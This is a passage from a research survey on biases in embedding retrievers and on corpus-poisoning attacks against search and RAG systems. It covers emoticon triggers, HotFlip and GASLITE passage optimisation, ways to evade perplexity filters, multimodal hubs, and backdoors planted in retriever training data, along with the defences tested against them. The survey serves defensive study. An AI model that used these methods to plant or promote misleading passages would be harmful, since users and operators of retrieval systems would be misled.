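An answer that appears late is usually in a long document, so a low score could be due to the answer's position or the document's length. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark designed to separate the two, finds position bias across the embedding models it covers, in both single-language and cross-language searches, and finds that it grows with document length. Most models give more weight to the beginning of a document, but NV-Embed-v2 gives more to the end, so an attacker who always puts the key claim first would do worse against that model.

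In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) rearranged the segments of long documents and measured how well the document's vector reflected each one. The vectors over-represented early segments, as well as segments in English and other languages with plentiful training data. The researchers trace the position effect to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token contributes, because early tokens receive more of it. Spreading attention more evenly when the model computes the vector made later segments easier to find, without retraining.

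Ordinary retraining may worsen position bias. Fayyaz and colleagues cite work by Coelho and colleagues (2024) in which this bias first appeared during contrastive pre-training and increased after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. Both 2026 papers measure how easy text is to find and do not try to promote a chosen document. Cutting documents into short passages, as most operators already do, should limit the effect of position bias.

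### True and false statements

Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, tested whether retrieval scores reflect truth. They compared nine embedding models and three rerankers with the language models they were built from. A reranker reads the query and a candidate together and reorders a shortlist. Each item in the test, FACTOR, has an opening sentence and four continuations, one true and three made false by a single altered detail. In one item, the true continuation mentions a "Telegraph Bill" and a false one mentions a "Wireless Bill".

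A language model's choice was the continuation with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. An embedding model's choice was the continuation whose vector had the highest cosine with that of the opening sentence. The language models typically chose correctly 60–70% of the time and the embedding models 25–35%, where guessing would give 25%. The embedding models scored 12 to 43 percentage points lower than the language models they were based on, with a median difference of 28. The best embedding model, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, scored 33.3%, against 67.4% for the language model it was based on.

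Wu and colleagues conclude that contrastive training makes a model lose factual knowledge, but their comparison can't establish this because it changes the scoring method as well as the training. The knowledge could still be in the network but have little effect on the cosine. Scoring the original language models' vectors by cosine would have helped to separate the effects of training and scoring. Either way, a false passage on the right subject can score as high as a true one.

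Two follow-up tests are also hard to interpret. Adding 996 continuations from other questions lowered the best embedding model's accuracy from 33.3% to 26.6%. Guessing among a thousand candidates would give 0.1%, so the model still rejected unrelated text well, and the altered copies remained its main difficulty. In the second test, GPT-4.1 reworded the true continuations to be as unlike the opening as possible. On questions that an embedding model and a reranker had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell to around 30%. Almost any change to the options would cause some of this drop, because a model that scores 33% on four options gets many of its correct answers by luck.

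The rewording test lowered the ranking of true statements but did not promote a chosen false one. Some rerankers scored higher than the embedding models, but all three scored below their original language models. Wu and colleagues recommend training that takes factual accuracy into account but did not test it.

### A symbol shared by query and passage

Attackers can exploit literal matching more precisely with rare symbols. In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted five passages containing a particular emoticon, a face made of punctuation marks, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They added the same emoticon to queries on unrelated subjects. By default, they inserted it four times at the start and four times at the end of each query and planted passage, so it can account for most of the tokens in a short question.

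Across six retrievers and three collections, the F1 score for retrieving the planted passages was between 0.96 and 1.00, and the attack success rate was above 99.9%. Queries without the emoticon retrieved none of the planted passages. As in *PoisonedRAG*, there were enough planted passages to fill all five retrieved places, and they usually filled them. A single emoticon at the start was enough for an F1 above 0.92, although Zhou and colleagues report that figure only for Contriever. Placing emoticons only at the end did not work.

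About 83% of the 96 emoticons tested gave an F1 near 1. Common emojis worked much less well, probably because the models had seen them more often in training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rare tokens shift the query's vector away from its usual region, and emoticons did lower retrieval quality on four standard datasets. But the shift alone can't explain the attack, because F1 was essentially zero in all 21 pairs tested where the query and the planted passages contained different emoticons.

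The paper also claims that larger models are more vulnerable, but the evidence is thin. Models with seven billion parameters or more scored 1.00 and smaller ones scored 0.96 to 0.99, and the two groups differ in many ways besides size. Still, the result shows that this weakness extends to embedding models built on large language models.

The emoticon acts like a trigger, even though nobody has tampered with the model. The attacker still needs access to the corpus, and someone must enter the right emoticon in a query. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users might paste it from social media or that attackers might submit the queries themselves, for example to manipulate an automated code review.

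Having GPT-4o paraphrase each query five times, then combining the answers, reduced both F1 and attack success to zero because the paraphrases dropped the emoticon. This requires the system to retrieve and answer five times per query. Two more cautious RAG designs, one of which answers from each passage separately before combining the results, still gave the attacker's answer in 76–91% of cases. Filtering by perplexity flagged too many clean texts. A classifier trained for the purpose was over 99% accurate, but only on emoticons. Zhou and colleagues propose training retrievers on more special symbols but do not test this.

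### Machine-written text

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers rank passages written by language models above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes it to the low perplexity of machine-written text. Two papers from 2026 confirm the effect in many retrievers but dispute that it is inherent to them.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reused Dai and colleagues' data, in which the language model Llama 2 had rewritten every passage of two collections. They merged the two versions into one corpus and calculated nDCG twice from the same ranking, first counting only the human versions as relevant and then only the machine versions. The reported bias is the difference as a percentage of the average of the two scores, with negative values favouring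 machine text. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum, which would give half the reported values.)

The retriever ANCE had a bias at rank one of −47.0 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and −26.9 on a version of Natural Questions. Over the first five results, the bias shrank to −14.2 and −9.4. Because the two versions of each text have the same meaning, the rank-one figure largely depends on which of two near-duplicates comes first.

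The retrievers that showed a consistent bias had all learned from MS MARCO, so Xion and Nejdl tested models before and after training on it. Negative scores indicate a preference for machine-written text. Contriever went from +19.9 to −25.5 on SciFact and from +17.7 to −22.6 on Natural Questions. E5 went from +51.0 to −17.2 on Natural Questions, but on SciFact it went from −117.2 to −37.7, so the training weakened its existing preference for machine-written text on that dataset. Fine-tuning on machine-written passages produced a strong preference for them.

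Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They measured the human-written share of the top five results minus the machine-written share, giving higher ranks more weight. The table counts the combinations of model and dataset in which the machine-written share was larger by any margin.

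| Retrievers | Machine text ahead |
|---|---|
| Five trained mainly on relevance labels | 70 of 70 |
| Five general-purpose embedding models | 29 of 70 |
| Three without relevance labels | 16 of 42 |
| The same three after fine-tuning on MS MARCO | 38 of 42 |

The general-purpose models vary widely. GTE favoured machine text on 13 of its 14 datasets, while BCE did so on only two. Fine-tuning weakened the preference for machine text in eight of the 42 cases, all of which had started with such a preference. As with E5 on SciFact, fine-tuning appears to move models towards a moderate preference for machine text, whether their initial preference was stronger or weaker than that.

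Length does not explain why retrievers trained on relevance labels favor machine-written passages. Huang and colleagues lengthened the machine versions, which were often shorter, beyond the human versions, and these retrievers still ranked them higher. They attribute the bias to the labels. Passages that annotators marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and to use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. Because the contrastive loss does not depend on why two texts match, a retriever can learn to score passages with these properties higher regardless of the query.

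Perplexity by itself explains little of this. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, its correlation with the retrieval score was between −0.021 and −0.033, or about 0.1% of the variation at most. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the fine-tuned retrievers' own encoders, and it agreed with relevance at a rate near chance. The vectors better support Huang and colleagues' explanation, because the average difference between relevant and non-relevant passages points in much the same direction as the average difference between machine and human versions.

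That suggests two remedies, both of which reduced the bias in tests. One retrains the model with negatives chosen to resemble the relevant passages in fluency and similar properties. The other leaves the weights unchanged and removes each vector's component along the shared direction.

These studies measured a general preference and did not try to promote a chosen page. But Llama 2's rewrites outranked the originals, so rewriting a page with a language model is a plausible way to raise its rank against nearly equivalent pages. None of the 13 retrievers is built on a large language model, so the result may not hold for the current leading retrievers.

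### Gender and political leaning

A retriever can also return more passages about one group or from one political side when other passages would answer the question equally well. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured this with 145 test questions whose answer could be either a man or a woman, such as one asking for a famous athlete, and 200 political questions with a liberal and a conservative answer. Their gender bias score is the share of questions whose top passage is about a woman minus the share whose top passage is about a man. Their political bias score is the conservative share minus the liberal share.

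The unmodified embedding model GTE-base scored −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics, so its top passages leaned towards men and liberal views. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the model's bias from the collection's. A collection with more passages about men would produce the same lean in a neutral retriever.

To find out how the lean carries into answers, they fine-tuned GTE-base in many ways towards passages about women or with conservative views. This gave 120 models, 60 for each kind of bias. They connected 20 of each to six language models while keeping the corpus fixed. The bias of the answers rose roughly in a straight line with the bias of the retrieved passages, which they write as

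$$R_b = s \cdot E_b + L_b + \epsilon$$

Here $R_b$ is the bias of the final answers, $E_b$ is the bias of the retrieved passages, $L_b$ is the bias of the language model without retrieval, and $\epsilon$ covers other influences. The slope $s$ is the sensitivity, or how much the bias of the answers changes for each unit of change in the bias of the passages.

Retrieved passages seem largely to replace Llama 3.1 405B's own political leaning on these questions. Its bias was −0.81 without passages and −0.47 with passages retrieved by GTE-base, and the fitted line reaches zero when the passages score 0.04. These figures imply a slope of about 1 and an answer bias of about −0.04 when the passages are balanced. If the model's own bias simply carried over, the answer bias with balanced passages would be −0.81, so $\epsilon$ is substantial here.

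Other language models gave balanced answers only when the passages leaned the opposite way, so a neutral retriever would not have produced neutral answers. For politics, balanced answers required a passage bias of 0.40 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.53 with Mistral 7B. For gender, the reported values for the Llama models ranged from 0.32 to 0.38.

Retraining reduced the bias with little loss in retrieval quality. On a general benchmark, the gender-adjusted models had an nDCG@1 of 0.519 to 0.528 and the politically adjusted ones 0.481 to 0.526, compared with 0.526 for GTE-base. A supplier could use the same light fine-tuning to bias a balanced system, and ordinary quality tests would show few signs of it. Kim and colleagues did not use the bias to promote particular documents.

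In their experiments, the language model read only the top passage. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) varies the political leaning of the passage at each rank when the language model reads two, three or five passages. Each position has less influence as the number of passages grows, and which positions matter most depends on the language model. Reordering or replacing passages can change the balance of the answers, but some language models have a lean of their own that no selection of passages fully corrects. Kim and colleagues also found a language model with such strong bias and low sensitivity that no adjustment to the retriever made its answers neutral.

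## Experiments with crafted passages against untouched models

Ordinary models have biases that favor some pages, but an attacker who relies on these biases has little control over which page ranks first for which question. Using the model's weights to craft a passage gives far more control. Researchers call planting such passages corpus poisoning.

### The first attack on unseen questions

Earlier attacks on neural search edited a passage to raise its rank for one query or a small set. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attempted the harder task of getting a small number of new passages into the top 20 for questions the attacker had never seen.

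The main obstacle is that text changes in whole steps. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip, a method from 2018 that gets around this. The first layer of a retriever turns each token $t$ into a vector $e_t$, and calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which moving that vector would raise the passage's score fastest. Replacing $t$ with another token $t'$ changes the similarity between a query $q$ and the crafted passage $a$ by roughly

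$$(e_{t'} - e_t)\cdot \nabla_{e_t}\,\mathrm{sim}(q,a)$$

A single matrix multiplication yields this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a word is a large one, so the attack calculates the true score for the most promising candidates and keeps the best. It starts from an ordinary 50-token passage and repeats this step thousands of times. To make several passages, it first groups the training questions with k-means, then crafts one passage for each group.

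The table shows the share of unseen Natural Questions queries for which at least one crafted passage reached the top 20. DPR is the retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
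| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, under 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for all five models. ColBERT, which uses a separate vector for each token, was harder to attack. Fifty passages of the usual length succeeded on 11.5% of questions, and passages five times as long succeeded on 20.1%.

These figures assume an attacker who has the complete set of training queries, a requirement of the method that *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out. For Natural Questions, that set contains 132,803 questions from the same source as the test questions.

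The attacker may not need questions from the right field, though, at least against Contriever. The 50 passages crafted from Natural Questions also reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance and 76.1% of queries in a collection of scientific papers. When Zhong and colleagues inserted, for each scientific query, only the passage that best matched the most similar training question, success fell to 25.2%. Most of the hits therefore came from passages aimed at other kinds of question, so overlap between the datasets doesn't explain the result. Long vectors are a likely explanation, since Contriever scores by inner product.

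Most of these passages were gibberish, which degrades a search engine but doesn't persuade anyone. Zhong and colleagues therefore also fixed a conspiracy claim at the start of the passage and optimised only the rest. This lowered the hit rate against Contriever from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

### GASLITE and three levels of knowledge

GASLITE, the attack that Ben-Tov and Sharif designed, always includes such a message. Each passage consists of the message, for example a negative statement about Harry Potter, and a suffix of 100 tokens that the attack optimises. The suffix pulls the passage's vector towards the centroid of the targeted queries. It usually reads as a jumble of words, some of them related to the topic. (The paper calls the suffix a trigger, but it doesn't activate anything hidden in the model.)

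The search follows the HotFlip scheme with three changes. It replaces several tokens in each round, and it averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the suffix to make the estimates more reliable. It also rejects any suffix that the tokenizer would split into different tokens after the attacker writes it out as text. Removing any one of these changes lowered attack success by 5% to 16%.

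The tokenizer check affects how to read earlier results, because an optimiser picks tokens but an attacker can only submit text. If the optimiser puts the tokens for "bas" and "ket" side by side, the tokenizer may read them as the single word "basket", which has a different vector. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, Zhong and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the tokens directly. When tested with written text, Zhong and colleagues' method sometimes did worse than pasting the target query into the passage, mainly because the tokenizer changed the chosen tokens.

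Ben-Tov and Sharif tested attackers with three levels of knowledge about the queries. The corpus was MS MARCO, with 8.8 million passages.

| The attacker knows | Passages added | Retrieval hit rate across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 100% on every model, always in first place |
| The topic, with half of its queries as a sample | 10 | Over 50% in the top ten on six models |
| 25,000 random queries on all subjects | 100 | 5–20% in the top ten on most models |

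The topic result is an average over eight topics, measured on the half of the queries the attacker had not seen. The hit rate within the top 100 was close to 100% on all nine models.

Ten passages are about 0.0001% of this corpus, but that percentage makes the attack seem more alarming than it is. Planted passages compete only with the genuine passages that score well for the same queries. Adding another 8.8 million passages on unrelated subjects would halve the percentage without making the attack harder. The number of planted passages per topic is a better measure of the attacker's effort.

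Unrelated queries were much harder to capture, as expected from the geometry. A single passage reached the top ten for none of them, and the method of Zhong and colleagues stayed below 6% even with the larger budgets. Zhong and colleagues originally reported far higher results, but under different test conditions. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted the top ten instead of the top 20, used a 5% sample of the training queries, required a fixed message and inserted real text.

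For single topics, GASLITE achieved most of what vectors placed exactly at the query centroids would achieve. A better method of searching for text would therefore add little under this approach. To do better, an attacker would have to plant more passages or find a better target than the centroid.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also simulated a product promotion against strong competition. They invented a phone brand, generated 150 questions that a buyer might ask, and added 200 passages promoting real brands to MS MARCO. Ten copies of a plain advertisement never reached the top ten on E5, but with optimised suffixes the advertisement did so for 76.2% of the held-out questions. Passages mentioning the iPhone did so for 75.0%, although the corpus contained about 115,000 passages with iPhone-related keywords. The same language model wrote the questions used for crafting and for testing, so real buyers'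 questions would probably vary more and be harder to target.

### Why Contriever is a poor test case

Much of the research on poisoning RAG systems has used Contriever as the retriever, and Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that this skews the results. Contriever was the easiest to manipulate of the nine models they tested. Zhong and colleagues found that a single crafted passage was retrieved for far more questions with Contriever than with any of the other four models they tested.

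Contriever is so easy to fool that testing on it can't separate strong attacks from weak ones. Filling the passage with sample queries, an old trick of search-engine spammers, works for whole topics on Contriever but fails on the other eight models. A researcher who tested only Contriever might conclude that attackers need no optimisation.

Part of the cause is vector length. Zhong and colleagues tried clipping, which shortens any passage vector above a chosen length. (The formula in their paper inverts the fraction and would lengthen long vectors further.) With a limit of 1.75, attack success on Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. With cosine scoring, which ignores vector length, the attack failed completely. Ben-Tov and Sharif also suspect that retrievers are weaker on queries unlike their training data, since Contriever never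 trained on MS MARCO.

### Filters for strange text and long vectors

Optimised text is easy to recognise. Zhong and colleagues scored passages by their likelihood under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the scores separated crafted passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. The same test also detects GASLITE's standard passages.

Ben-Tov and Sharif then changed the attack to get past the filter. One variant adds perplexity to the search objective to favour fluent suffixes. Another uses only tokens to which GPT-2 assigns a high probability at that point in the text. The simplest shortens the suffix to ten tokens. All three kept most of their success against E5 after filtering.

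Their filter was lenient because they set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage. A web corpus contains lists, part numbers and broken text, so this maximum is very high. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks, but the number of genuine passages it rejected would rise quickly. Rejecting the 1% of MS MARCO with the highest perplexity would remove 88,000 passages, nearly all of them genuine. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with their emoticons.

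Filtering by vector length worked better. Ben-Tov and Sharif removed every passage with a longer vector than any genuine passage, which stopped the standard attack on Contriever-MS. A variant that penalises long vectors got past the filter, but with ten passages it reached the top ten for only 9.6% of topic queries. Without the filter, a single standard passage did so for nearly all topic queries on the same model. The paper correctly says that both filters can be bypassed, but bypassing the length filter cost the attack about nine tenths of its effect, so the defence partly succeeded. The length filter does not protect models that use cosine similarity.

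### Hubs in image and audio search

An attacker who uses images or sounds does not have to search over discrete words. Zhang and colleagues created adversarial hubs by adjusting the pixels of arbitrary images so that each image's vector moved towards the centroid of 100 random captions. They changed the pixels by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, which left the pictures recognisable.

The caption search described earlier used ImageBind, a model that places text, images and sound in one vector space. In that search, a crafted image ranked first about 200 times as often as the strongest natural hub. The table compares three kinds of search on ImageBind. The last column gives an item's chance of reaching the top ten if the ranking were random.

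| Search | Items searched | Hub ranked first | Hub in top ten | Top ten by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image by caption | 5,000 | 85.1% | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Sound by caption | 816 | 52.2% | 81.3% | 1.2% |
| Image by image | 200 | 5.5% | 87.7% | 5.0% |

All three collections are tiny compared with those of a real search engine. A larger collection would contain more close matches for each query, so a hub would need a higher score to outrank them. The top-ten rate for image-to-image search makes the attack look especially strong because ten results make up a twentieth of that collection. On another model, OpenCLIP-ViT, the adversarial hub in image-to-image search ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

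Searching across media is easier to attack because genuine matches have low scores. In ImageBind, an image and its correct caption have an average cosine of 0.311. Two random captions have a cosine of 0.219, so the centroid formula predicts that the centre of a large set of captions will have a cosine of about 0.47 with each caption. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. Their crafted images had an average cosine of 0.392 with the captions, higher than the 0.311 for correct images. When the query is an image, genuine matches score much higher and the centre no longer outscores them.

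The hub mostly takes the top place and leaves the rest of the ranking intact. After Zhang and colleagues added it to the caption search, the right image came first for 10.9% of queries, down from 48.4%, but it was still in the top ten for 79.8%, down from 81.0%. An operator who monitored only how often the right image reached the top ten would see almost no change.

Engineers already had corrections for natural hubs, and Zhang and colleagues tested one called querybank normalisation. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and records how similar each item is to them. If an item ranks first for any query in the bank, the system adjusts its score for new queries. It applies an exponential to the item's similarity scores, then divides the new query's score by the sum of the scores for the bank queries most similar to the item. An item that is close to everything has a large sum, so it drops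 down the ranking.

The correction worked well against the universal hub. The share of queries for which the hub ranked first fell from 85.1% to zero, and the share for which it ranked in the top ten fell from 99.0% to 12.2%, while ordinary retrieval improved slightly. But the system has to update its records whenever someone adds an item, and the correction doesn't work on a new hub until it does. With a version of the method that needs less computation, the hub still reached the top ten for 45.2% of queries.

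Hubs aimed at one subject remained mostly effective after the correction. Zhang and colleagues defined a subject as either all captions containing a given word or a cluster of captions with similar vectors. Hubs for a word ranked first for 28.6% of the targeted captions without the correction and 22.9% with it. For clusters, the figures were 100% and 95.3%. A bank of typical queries contains few on any one subject, so such a hub's total across the bank is small and the correction barely lowers its score.

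The perfect score for clusters probably overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the hubs seem to have been tested on the same captions that defined their centroids. A stricter test used captions from other datasets to craft the hubs. In that test, the cluster hubs ranked first for 72% to 97% of the targeted captions, depending on the dataset, and the word hubs for 18% to 67%.

### Attacks without the model's weights

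An attacker who knows the exact question doesn't always need the embedding model's weights, because a passage that contains the question will resemble it. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested query stuffing, which here meant pasting the query after an unrelated message. This put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model. The black-box version of *PoisonedRAG* adds the query to a false passage on the right subject. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested it on Natural Questions with Contriever, and the system retrieved 96% of the planted passages, compared with 100% for the version that uses the weights. The weights matter more when the attacker knows only the topic, because query stuffing then failed on every model but Contriever.

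An attacker who does not know the target model can also craft a passage on a public model and hope that it works on the target. For text, Zhong and colleagues found almost no transfer between models. The success rate was below 0.5% even between Contriever and Contriever-MS, which share an origin, and zero between unrelated models. The passages crafted for Contriever also never reached the top 20 under BM25, a keyword-ranking formula. Each passage was optimised against a single model, so these results do not rule out transfer from passages optimised against several.

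Crafted images transferred better between related models. Zhang and colleagues crafted hubs on three models at once and tested them on a fourth. When the fourth was ImageBind or OpenCLIP-ViT, the hubs ranked first for about 76% of captions. However, ImageBind builds on OpenCLIP-ViT's image encoder, and each of these two models was used to craft the hubs tested on the other. On the two models with a different design, the hubs ranked first for at most 0.2% of captions. A rare or private model therefore gives operators some protection, but a lightly modified public model may give very little.

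Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image search application from Pinecone, a company that sells vector databases. The application uses a private variant of CLIP, an image and text model, but they crafted the hubs on a public one. In the same set of 200 images, the hubs reached the top five for 31.7% of queries, compared with about 2.5% by chance.

An attacker with no similar model can submit trial images and watch the scores. With 100,000 trials per hub, this method put the hub in the top ten for 15% to 23% of captions on all four models. It is less effective than a hub that transfers well from a similar model, but the attacker doesn't have to guess the target model's design. If the attacker has to use the operator's own service, the operator may notice the large number of requests.

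### Scanning a collection for hubs

If a crafted item works by appearing in many searches, a defender can look for items that appear too often. The open-source scanner of Habler and colleagues runs sample queries from across the collection and counts how often each item ranks in the top 20, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then measures how far each count lies above the median, in units of the typical deviation from the median. Using medians keeps a few items with extremely high counts from distorting the scale.

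An item's score also depends on whether the searches that return it cover many different subjects, whether it keeps its rank when the queries are changed slightly at random, and whether the collection contains near-copies of it. Checking the range of subjects raised the share of universal hubs that the scanner found by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The main tests used three collections of about 5,000 items each, two of images and one of financial text. The defender reviews a fixed number of the highest-scoring items.

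| Collection | Planted hubs | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (images) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Food-101 (images) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| FiQA (financial text) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The paper also states in one caption that reviewing 0.1% of the two image collections finds every hub, but that review would cover only five or six items, too few to include all ten hubs.

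Habler and colleagues made the planted hubs by optimising vectors directly, without finding an image or text that produces them. Such a vector can lie exactly at the centre of the queries, where it is easiest to detect. Real crafted passages fall short of the centre and may get lower scores, so the detector's recall on passages written by an attack such as GASLITE could be lower than these results suggest.

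#### False alarms in a large collection

As in the earlier example of a thousand models, false alarms can far outnumber real finds. Suppose a corpus of one million passages contains ten planted ones, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 genuine passages, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Someone would have to read all the flagged passages, or the operator would have to delete about 1,000 genuine ones to remove the nine planted ones.

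The 0.1% in Habler and colleagues' own large test is instead a review budget: the defender inspects the 1,000 highest-scoring passages in a million, whatever their scores. They ran the scanner on one million MS MARCO passages without planting anything. Of these, 99.9% scored below 5.0 and none scored above 10. The hubs planted in the small collections had scored between 13 and 17, so they suggest investigating anything above 10.

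The clean scores and the attack scores come from collections of very different sizes, so a score based on distance from the median may not mean the same thing in both. In the small tests, 10,000 queries with 20 results each gave an item 40 appearances on average. If the scan of a million passages used the same number of queries, the average was 0.2, and at least 80% of passages never appeared. If the scores did carry over, this threshold would catch the planted hubs with no false alarms, instead of 1,000. Planting hubs in the large corpus and counting how many score above 10 would show whether the threshold still catches them.

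#### Hubs that only one topic reveals

The scanner has more trouble with hubs aimed at a single subject. Habler and colleagues placed ten of them in a collection along with 15 harmless items that many different queries retrieved. The top ten items the defender reviewed were all harmless, even though the AUROC was 0.995. At that AUROC, about 25 harmless items outscore the average planted one in a collection of 5,000, and about 5,000 do in a collection of a million.

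Restricting the sampled queries to the targeted subject raised the detection rate to 100%. A defender who doesn't know which subject is under attack has to scan each one separately, and each scan produces its own list of suspects. The subjects must also be narrow enough for a crafted passage to stand out. Suppose a passage appears for 60% of the questions about one politician, and one sampled query in 10,000 concerns that politician. A scan with 10,000 queries would retrieve the passage 0.6 times on average, too few to distinguish it from an ordinary passage. Passages written for a single question, as in *PoisonedRAG*, are even harder to find this way because they aren't hubs.

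Detection also gets worse when an attacker plants many items, because they shift the baseline that the scanner uses for comparison. With up to 2% of the collection planted, the AUROC was 1.00 in all five collections in which Habler and colleagues tested this. At 30%, the average was 0.82, and a collection of program code had an AUROC of 0.62. An operator should be able to notice additions on that scale by other means. Habler and colleagues leave for future work the case of attackers who know about the scanner and adapt to it.

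### When the language model checks its context

Most of the results so far measure how often a passage is retrieved. In a RAG system, an attack also depends on whether the language model relies on the passage. Dai and colleagues tested whether ordinary instructions to the model affect attack success, using five earlier poisoning attacks, including GASLITE and both versions of *PoisonedRAG*. They report that average attack success fell from 82.3% to 22.3% when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) included an instruction to check the context.

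The tests used the Natural Questions dataset, the Contriever retriever and three language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-Max. The paper's main table shows some of the results, covering 15 combinations of attack and model. The average drop across these combinations is slightly smaller than the headline figures.

| Instruction to the language model | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Answer briefly | 76.7% |
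| Use real-world knowledge | 43.1% |
| Check the context for false information | 39.2% |
| Check the context and use real-world knowledge | 26.7% |

With GASLITE, the system retrieved the planted passages every time and gave the wrong answer in 86% of cases with the brief prompt and 31% with the strictest one. The retriever returned the same passages under every prompt, so the prompt alone accounts for the difference. GPT-4o mini was still the most easily misled of the three models, giving GASLITE's answer 47% of the time under the strictest prompt, compared with 21% for DeepSeek R1.

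Some of the drop may not come from the instruction to check, because the stricter prompts also leave out the request for a brief answer, which Dai and colleagues say makes a model less likely to correct errors. A cleaner comparison would keep that request and add only the instruction to check. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Whether a large language model can check a passage against its training also depends on the kind of question. Natural Questions covers facts that appear in Wikipedia, many of which the model has already learned. Its training offers no check on questions about a company's internal policy, last week's news or the battery life of a new phone, and operators use RAG largely for questions like these. An instruction to trust prior knowledge can also make the model reject a correct passage that contradicts something outdated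 in its training.

When a study measures only retrieval, its hit rate is only a rough upper limit on how many answers the planted text can change. If GASLITE's passages reach the results for 60% of the queries on a topic, and the message changes the model's answer as often as in the strictest test here, about 19% of answers would change. That estimate is on the high side for an attack on a whole topic, where a planted passage may be only one of ten results. The limit doesn't apply in the same way to a search page, where a person sees the planted text directly.

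Attackers could respond by planting a second kind of passage that tells the model to trust the retrieved text without checking it. Such an instruction is unrelated to the user's question, so getting it retrieved is hard. Dai and colleagues tried three ways of optimising one. HotFlip ranked it first for 10% of queries, and a method designed for fluent text did so for 9%. GASLITE reached 100%, but its text had a perplexity of about 2,800, compared with 35 for normal text. They concluded that optimising text cannot make an instruction both easy to retrieve and natural to read, and altered the retriever instead. That conclusion may be premature, because their comparison did not include GASLITE's fluent variants.

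## Experiments with backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can alter a retriever's training data can teach it a hidden link between a pattern in queries and a pattern in passages. The attacker can later promote almost any text that carries the passage pattern, without optimising it against the finished model. Long and colleagues used grammatical errors for both patterns in work that first appeared as *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Passage Retrievers for Disseminating Misinformation* (2024).

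### How a shared pattern becomes a shortcut

Contrastive training rewards anything that helps the model pick the right passage from a set of candidates. If someone adds grammatical errors to a fifth of the training questions and to the passages that answer them, "both texts contain errors" becomes a useful clue. A simplified score separates this clue from meaning:

$$s(q,p) = m(q,p) + b\,t(q)\,t(p)$$

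Here $m$ is the match in meaning, $t$ is 1 for a text with errors and 0 for one without, and $b$ is the bonus that the model gives when both texts have errors. The bonus starts near zero. For a poisoned pair, differentiating the contrastive loss with respect to $b$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\frac{P_{\text{clean}}}{\tau}$$

where $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the total probability that the model currently assigns to error-free candidates and $\tau$ is the temperature. The slope is negative, so training pushes $b$ up for as long as error-free passages receive any probability. In terms of vectors, the encoders learn to add a component in one common direction to every text with errors.

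For a question without errors, $t(q)$ is zero and so is the bonus, which is why a backdoored retriever can keep its clean performance. For a question with errors, every passage with errors gains $b$, whatever its subject. If the best genuine passage has no errors and a match of 0.80, an advertisement with errors and a match of 0.50 ranks higher once $b$ exceeds 0.30. A real network doesn't separate grammar from meaning this neatly, but the formula accounts for much of the experimental results.

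### Grammatical errors as the trigger

A secret trigger works only when somebody types it, so Long and colleagues used grammatical errors, which ordinary users would enter by accident. They compiled 1,037 substitutions, such as a wrong article or verb form, from a collection of student essays in which annotators had marked 27 types of mistake. They inserted these at random, choosing each about as often as the students had made that mistake.

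In the main experiment, they added grammatical errors to 20% of the training pairs, at an error rate of 10%. Each question kept its correct passage, so a reviewer would see a correct pair with sloppy grammar. They trained DPR, the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, on these data and used it to search the same 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages. They added errors to 10,000 of these passages, chosen at random, to stand in for the attacker's texts.

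The first two columns of figures show how often at least one planted passage reached the top five. The last two show how often the correct passage reached the top five for questions without errors.

| Question set | Planted, no errors | Planted, with errors | Correct, clean model | Correct, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
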